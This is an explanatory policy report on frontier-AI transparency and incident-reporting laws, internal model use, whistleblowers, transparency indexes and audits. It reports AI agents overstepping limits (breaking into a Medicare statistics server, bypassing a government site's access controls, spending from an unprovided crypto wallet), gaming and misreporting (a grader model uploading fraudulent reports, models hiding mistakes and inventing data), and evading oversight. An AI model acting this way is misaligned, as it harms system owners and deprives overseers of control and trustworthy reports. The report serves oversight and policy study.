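The definition of a reportable incident in California and New York excludes most near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state until it led to someone being hurt. By then the thieves might have had the model for a year. The best time to tell the government would have been the first week, when officials could still warn likely targets.

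This fits poorly with the statute's stated purpose. California's legislators wanted public authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a risk that has already injured someone is no longer emerging. The deception clause is too narrow to cover all the risks that haven't yet injured anyone. For example, an agent could break into another company's computers without ever deceiving its own developer, particularly if nobody at the developer is watching.

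Aviation accidents are too rare for regulators to learn enough from them alone, so since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States report their mistakes and close calls. Pilots have a reason to use it because reporting an unintentional violation can spare them a penalty. If several AI developers had the same minor problem, a similar system could alert governments before another developer had a major one.

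The case for a narrow definition is that models misbehave constantly during training. A developer that had to report every attempt to cheat on a test might send thousands of reports a week, and the Office of Emergency Services would probably stop reading them. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the main design choices California still faces. It also argues that the state must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

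A wider definition of an incident could include the theft of a frontier model's weights and a model's unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system. Both are serious whether or not anyone has been hurt. Including them would catch the most worrying near misses without burying officials in reports of every failed test. Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would extend federal incident reporting to near misses.

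### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it nearly twelve weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

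The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

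OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

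The table shows how each deadline applies to the case, assuming the model was large enough to count as a frontier model. Each deadline runs from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Deadline if it had applied |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and nothing published about the case suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI's own monitoring | 27 August |
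| New York's RAISE Act | No. It takes effect in January 2027, and its definition would probably have excluded the breach anyway | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful. The breach was outside Europe, involved an internal model, and may not have caused serious enough harm | 17 August, under the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches |

So OpenAI probably broke none of these deadlines, although it sent its email after all three dates. The main American law on frontier AI apparently didn't require the company to tell anyone that an AI agent had hacked a government computer system in another country.

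Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia. The list of bodies with which California can share a report doesn't include foreign governments, though federal officials might have passed the news on. Neither California's statute nor New York's requires a developer to notify the owner of a system that its model has broken into. That duty would have been the most useful one for Services Australia, because the flaw in its server stayed open until somebody told the agency.

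The rules also don't cover the first part of the delay. Almost eight weeks passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it. Each of these deadlines starts only when the developer knows something about the incident, so a company that never checks its logs can't miss one. In California, the closest requirement to a duty to check is that a large developer's safety framework describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents. A rule could close some of this gap by requiring developers to review the activity of agents with internet access within, say, a week.

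Australia caused some of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A company with an urgent report needs a known contact who will read it at once, and the reporting systems in California and New York should at least provide that.

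### OpenAI's published incidents

By then, OpenAI had begun to publish incidents that no law required it to report. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases from the previous six months. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The six cases arose during training or evaluation, and in some of them models hid mistakes or invented data.

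By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI marked two of the four newest cases as critical. In one of these, a model got around the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on. In another of the four, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

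Few if any of the incidents that Forlini describes look reportable under SB 53. The most likely candidate happened on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. That could count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. But OpenAI would have had to report it only if the behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge that.

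The published cases are useful because they show causes as well as consequences. In the hospital case, an automated grader had marked some of the model's responses correct despite how the model obtained the data. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had argued in September that OpenAI's agents probably learned to cheat because graders sometimes rewarded successful cheating in training. Other developers also use automated graders, so they can check for the same fault. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to cover all of that activity.

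OpenAI has publicly disclosed far more in this way than California or New York would have required. But the company decides which cases to include, how serious they are and when to publish them, and it can stop whenever it likes. Its rivals have no duty to do the same. A company that publishes 19 incidents may look more dangerous than one that publishes none, even if it has simply searched harder. A legal duty on all large developers would remove most of that disadvantage.

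### Models that stay inside the company

Developers must issue a transparency report only when they release a model, so the report would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was an internal model. A company could train a model in January, use it all year to write code and run experiments, and never release it, so the public might not learn that it existed.

Release is a poor trigger even for models the company eventually sells. An internal version may lack the safeguards described in the public report. The company may also have used it for months before the report came out, on work that matters more than most customers' work. A faulty or hostile model could distort safety research, insert hidden weaknesses into software, or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Charnock and colleagues therefore define internal deployment by the work a model does, such as AI research, generating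 training data or testing other models. Their definition includes publicly available models if the developer gives them these privileged tasks.

Under SB 53, a large developer must cover internal use in its published framework. Every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only people with a specific need to know may see these summaries.

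An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models. Late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The requirement is loose. California doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the office in writing. In New York, the office must agree to the change. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise, unless it had promised one in its own framework. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a company could leave out the Medicare breach if it decided that the agent could never have caused harm on that scale.

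The EU Code of Practice covers internal use in the Model Report. Signatories must describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. This gives the AI Office some of what California leaves out, though the Code doesn't specify the details either.

### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would fill in these details. The table gives examples from each of their four categories.

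| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research and programming; the share of computing that internal models use | Outsiders can see how fast the company's AI is improving and where it may be dangerous | Competitors learn about research plans, and may speed up their own work |
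| Usage | The tasks models perform; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on the training process a human expert reviews | Officials can estimate how much damage an accident could do | The answers may reveal trade secrets or attract unwelcome scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Experts can find weaknesses before a model or an attacker does | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn how to avoid the safeguards |
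| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff respond to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether the company has prepared for obvious dangers, including misuse by its own staff | The company may avoid examining itself closely, so as to have nothing bad to report |

There is evidence that disclosing safeguards is useful. David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix. Publishing the same findings would have been dangerous.

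Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of the risks by publishing a general account and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. A developer could reveal that it monitors its agents without explaining what sets off an alarm. But a regulator may take action if it learns of weak safeguards, so a company with weak safeguards has reason to be vague even in private. Public governance disclosures could also lower standards if a company defended its own weak rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones.

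If a company can't answer every question, the researchers would start with four facts:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and what it plans to do about them;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- which safeguards it uses for internal models;
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The proportion of changes that an expert reviews may be the most informative of these disclosures, because officials can follow it over time. If it fell from 90% to 20% in two quarters, they would know that AI systems were shaping their successors with much less supervision, even if the company sounded as confident as before in its risk assessment.

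The researchers want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but a company could start using a much more capable model the day after it reported. Requiring an earlier report after a significant change covers that case, but it relies on the company to notice and admit that the change is significant.

The researchers also argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can later use against them. That seems too optimistic, because the record helps only if someone obtains evidence that contradicts it, and outsiders can't test a model that has never left the company. The researchers accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check them.

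In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as a way to give Washington a closer look at the practice. SB 53's summaries don't necessarily provide this, because a company could hand most of its research to AI and truthfully report that it had found no catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* identifies recursive self-improvement as a challenge that California has yet to address. In recursive self-improvement, AI fully automates AI research and progress may accelerate sharply. Officials would be more likely to anticipate this if companies had to report how much of their research AI already did. Competitors would also want these figures, so a confidential report seems more suitable than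 a public one.

### Whistleblowers

Companies write all of these reports themselves, so if one skips an assessment or leaves out an incident, an employee may be the only person able to tell the government. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

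SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
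- the company has violated SB 53.

The employee can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate. These protections don't extend to someone who talks to a journalist.

The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem. For example, it excludes an engineer who builds data centres and overhears that the company has hidden a test result, because that engineer isn't responsible for safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process, although outside testers may know a model's dangers better than most of the staff. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which can protect them if they report a violation of SB 53. It is less clear that that law would protect them if they reported a danger that broke no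 law.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees raise concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It need not share a report with any director or officer accused in it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the rules give her a realistic chance against a company with far more money. Suppose a safety researcher reports a skipped biology test to the Attorney General and loses her job a month later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can make the company pay her legal fees and order temporary relief while the case continues.

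New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. Earlier drafts included it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found whistleblower protection in most of them, naming only RAISE and the Seoul commitments as exceptions.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of protection | SB 53, plus the general whistleblower law | General labour law only | General whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of its own rules |
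| Who is protected | Under SB 53, employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents | Employees, former employees and many independent contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act |
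| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | A supervisor or a public body | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

New York's general labour law partly makes up for the omission in its AI law. It covers many contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and applies to dangers below catastrophic scale. But the AI law doesn't make developers set up an anonymous channel or remind safety staff of their rights, and people who don't know that the law protects them are less likely to speak up.

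The Medicare breach shows how limited California's protection is. Suppose a member of OpenAI's security team had wanted to warn Australia in mid-August, while the company was still preparing its account. SB 53 would not have protected an email to Services Australia, because a foreign agency isn't a federal authority. A report to California's Attorney General might not have qualified either. The company had probably not violated SB 53 by keeping the breach to itself, so the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that an agent that had read some files on a statistics server posed a catastrophic danger.

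## How much do developers disclose in practice?

Developers publish a lot about how customers may use their models, but much less about how they built them or what happened after release. In the broadest measurement, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100 for transparency. SB 53 has since made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers in California, but independent readers still find the frameworks vague and their revisions hard to follow.

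### How the transparency index works

Researchers at Stanford and other universities published the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. "Foundation model" is roughly another name for a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators:

- 34 on what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing;
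- 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it;
- 36 on what happens afterwards, such as rules for users, monitoring and effects on society.

The researchers based the indicators on the academic literature, recent changes in the industry and their experience with earlier editions. Outside experts then reviewed the list. Each indicator has a written standard and an example of a good answer. To earn the point for describing a model's capabilities, for instance, a company must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. In earlier editions, a description as broad as "text generation" could be enough.

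All points count equally, so a company earns as much for reporting how much water its training run used as for publishing the results of its risk tests. It could score fairly well and still leave out the facts that matter most for safety. A point also shows only that the company answered the question, since the researchers usually can't check whether the answer is true.

The team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

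Companies could then respond to their draft scores. On average they clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators and gained about 10 points. The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they used the reports to release new information. The index therefore also measures how much effort a company puts into cooperating with the researchers.

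### Three editions compared

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The table shows each company's score in the 2025 edition. Some of these scores are calculated from the yearly changes and group averages that the researchers report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
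| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Most of the 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The four companies added in 2025 averaged about 22.

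Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, nine were unchanged, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's official summary, adds that the team deliberately made several indicators harder to meet.

The team also changed how it collected information. In 2023 it used only what companies had already made public. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and released new information on about 17 indicators each, which explains much of that year's rise. In 2025 only some companies wrote reports. Mistral, which fell the most, wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025.

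The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed in 2024. That year, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset, but neither did so in 2025. Meta stopped giving the number of chips it used and published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. These are examples the researchers picked, so they don't show how common such reversals are. Several major developers probably became more secretive, but by less than the headline average suggests.

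No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores are from 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could fine anyone for a missing training-data summary.

### What companies reveal and what they withhold

Companies' scores varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Average share of points in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for people and businesses that use the model | 75% |
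| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Who uses the model, and with what benefits | 29% |
| Computing, energy and water | 26% |
| Amount and types of use | 25% |
| Size and contents of the training data | 15% |

Companies are best at publishing documents they would need anyway, such as terms of use, which tell customers what they may do with a model and help the developer in court. Good test results attract customers, but a company that publishes bad ones may be sued. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

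The capability results are less informative than they look because none of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the capability being tested. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. Developers disclose the least about this for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most computing power and are therefore the most likely to fall under the frontier AI laws.

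Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing as a competitive advantage. Google told the researchers that exact figures could help competitors work out its methods. But IBM earned every available point for data, computing and other inputs, so companies have considerable choice about what they disclose. IBM's flagship model cost about $10 million to build, however, and a company that had spent hundreds of millions might lose more by explaining its methods.

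Disclosure also seems to depend on who the customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from, which someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't do.

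### The Frontier Model Forum and the EU Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that works on AI safety, scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google had the same result on 82.

Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose to the index. They think the five companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. The earlier scores fit this explanation fairly well. In 2023 the same companies ranged from 12 to 54, and the gap between the highest and lowest has since shrunk from 42 points to 15. Amazon rose out of the bottom group, while Meta and OpenAI lost their lead. However, the companies have much else in common, including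 size, competitors and legal risks, any of which could have produced similar scores without a shared concern about rankings.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on average than those that didn't, but this doesn't show that signing made them more open. The companies that wrote their own reports did so in May and June 2025, before the final Code appeared in July. A company that already had good documentation would also find it easier to sign. Without IBM, the signatories' lead falls to about 4 points. The signatories also include two of the three lowest scorers, Mistral and xAI, though xAI signed only one chapter.

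The Code may have affected the content of some documents. For example, Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which matches one of the risks that signatories must consider. Such a change would not necessarily earn a point on the index. The index team concludes that the Code had not yet influenced the scores, although Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped to write the Code and might be expected to favor it.

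### Grades for safety practice

A company can be open about a careless safety programme, so other organisations grade companies' safety practices rather than their openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Staff collected public documents and surveyed the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

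Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

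SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, looked only at safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company might promise in its framework to avoid "severe" harm without giving any measurable condition for it. Most frameworks also had almost nothing on how the company would look for dangers it hadn't already thought of. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so at least some of the gaps seem easy to fix.

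| | Transparency index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether companies disclose specified facts | Safety practices and policies, including openness | Commitments in safety frameworks |
| Who decides | Researchers applying yes-or-no standards | A panel of experts using their own judgement | SaferAI's staff applying weighted criteria |
| Highest score | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% |
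| Likely bias | Favours companies that cooperate and answer many minor questions | Favours companies that share the panel's concern about extreme risks | Favours detailed promises, whether or not the company keeps them |

The AI Safety Index leaves the most room for opinion, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator and the individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, intends the index to create "reputational pressure", and several panel members are prominent critics of the industry. The reviewers criticised companies for working with the military and for lobbying against regulation, so a company could publish everything about its safety work and still get a poor grade.

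SaferAI's criteria are easier to inspect because it publishes its reasons for every score. But it took the criteria largely from a proposal that one of its staff helped write, and a young industry is bound to look bad when compared with nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

How transparent a developer appears depends on what is measured. DeepSeek scored only slightly below OpenAI on the transparency index, mainly because it published technical details about its model and training. But it failed the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers found no published safety framework. xAI and Mistral ranked near the bottom of both indexes.

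### What California's laws have produced

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks by June 2026. Its reviewers still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. As CSIS notes, the state laws that passed mostly mirrored existing industry practice, so developers might have published these frameworks even without SB 53.

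Transparency reports vary widely in length. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. Anthropic published a 212-page system card, while OpenAI provided far less text and far fewer test results, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on LessWrong. SB 53 sets no minimum length, so the difference alone doesn't suggest a violation. Nobody seems to have published a study checking these reports against each of the law's requirements.

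The evidence is better on how companies revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced each commitment through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a risk threshold or how firmly the company had committed itself, then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change. The table covers the eight revisions Zhu traced this way that came with such an account.

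| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made clear what had changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

In one case, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version of the threshold dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

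In Zhu's study, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, since staff may prefer to write about what they have added.

SB 53 doesn't appear to have made revisions clearer so far. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. Among the two companies with revisions in both periods, the share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind.

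xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The last, between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 material changes. This sits awkwardly with SB 53's requirement to justify a material change within 30 days, although Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, and the statute doesn't define "material".

Zhu's percentages are approximate. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification and the repeat checks, and no other person classified the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether an account described a change fully or only in part. They matched much more often on whether the account mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is probably the most reliable.

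Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing each edit would provide much of this information, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its main framework. It didn't publish one for the largest revision, in which Zhu found 86 material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of its separate legal compliance framework, so readers can't check the changes it lists.

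Training-data disclosures under AB 2013 are even vaguer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all posted one, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). OpenAI's is short and lists "publicly available data", data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google uses one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models, but acknowledges that it may train on copyrighted material and consumer information. A musician can learn from either disclosure only that the company might have used her songs.

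No figures from SB 53's incident reports have been published yet, and the law didn't cover the breakouts by AI agents in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute concerned a promise in OpenAI's safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

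OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Its framework requires extra safeguards for models at that level, to protect against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

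Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the original wording was clear. (Encode's president sits on the AI Safety Index panel.) The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. If the rules were unclear, it said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

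If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI needed the safeguards as soon as it rated the model "high", whatever its autonomy tests showed, but if OpenAI is right, whether it needed them depends on those tests. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, so an outsider would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

OpenAI's explanation could be true, but its timing weakens it. A company that decides what a promise means in the same report that announces a release can choose the reading that allows the release. OpenAI would have been more convincing if it had amended the framework first and explained why.

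California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise and the model's risk rating.

### What different audiences need

Most of these measurements count what companies publish but don't assess whether readers can use it. Smith and colleagues helped fill that gap by surveying users, builders and policy specialists about 13 kinds of transparency. Six were things people might see while using a product, such as sources for an answer or a sign of how confident the model is. The other seven concerned oversight, including independent audits and information about training data. Users were the least satisfied of the three groups.

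Respondents rated the importance of each feature and said whether the AI tool they used had it. The researchers put both answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted availability from importance. For example, if users rated the importance of source citations at 80, and half of those who gave a definite answer said their tool provided citations, the gap would be 30 points. The gaps were substantially larger for users than for builders.

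The three groups mostly agreed that transparency should help ensure that answers were accurate and their data stayed private. But their priorities changed with the situation, and their jobs affected those priorities more in some situations than in others. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug needs to know whether the answer is reliable. A developer who builds a medical product on the same model needs to know how often it gets such questions wrong, and a regulator may need records that could support a legal case.

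A 212-page system card might help the developer and the regulator, but few patients will read it. The summaries of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires are even further from what most users want, although they may matter more to public safety. The transparency index has a similar limitation, because a company can earn a point for information that only a specialist would understand.

The survey measures what people think is available, which may differ from what companies have published. Some users who said their tool had no public documentation may never have seen it. For them, a short explanation or a link inside the product would probably help more than another long report on the company's website.

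## How can outsiders check what developers say?

The transparency index can show that a company answered a question, but its researchers usually can't tell whether the answer is true. To find out, somebody has to compare the answer with the company's private records. An audit does this. It is an independent check of a company's claims, conduct or systems against a stated standard. For now, outsiders mostly see what companies choose to show them, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would add a stricter check for the biggest companies.

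### Three questions an auditor can ask

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that two outside laboratories will test every new model for biological risk, and that it will add safeguards if a model scores above 50% on a certain virology test. On release day it reports that its new model scored 40%. An auditor could ask:

- Did the company follow its own framework? The auditor would look for contracts with two laboratories and for test records dated before the release.
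- Are the company's statements true? The auditor would compare the reported 40% with the raw results, or run the test again.
- Is the framework good enough? The auditor would judge whether a model that scores 45% could already help someone make a weapon.

A company can do well on one question and badly on another. If both laboratories tested the model and it really scored 40%, the company kept its promise and told the truth, even if its threshold was far too high. The questions also require different skills. An accountant can check whether a test took place before a release, but only a few specialists can judge what score should worry a government.

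An auditor could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and the Midas Project interpreted the same promise differently. The public had only the promise's wording and OpenAI's later explanation of it. An auditor with access to emails and meeting notes from before the release might have learned whether OpenAI's staff had always understood the promise that way.

| Audit | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its statements true? | Is the framework good enough? |
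|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | In part | No |
| FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit | Yes | Not directly | No |
| FRONTIER Act's assessment by a licensed organisation | Yes | Where it affects the assessment | Yes |

Audits under the Illinois law, SB 315, mainly check whether a company keeps its own promises. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, auditors must check compliance with a whole section of the statute. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so auditors must check whether some of the company's statements are true. But an auditor who thought a threshold was dangerously high could not fail the company for it, because the statute only requires a framework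 to describe the company's approach.

### The Illinois audit

The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The statute sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards are long established and more settled than any in AI safety.

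The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. For security, the company may make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The statute doesn't explicitly require these restrictions to be proportionate. A ban on notes could make it very hard to compare several hundred pages of test logs with a published summary. The statute refers only to materials, so an auditor may need the company's consent to interview a researcher or run the model.

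The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
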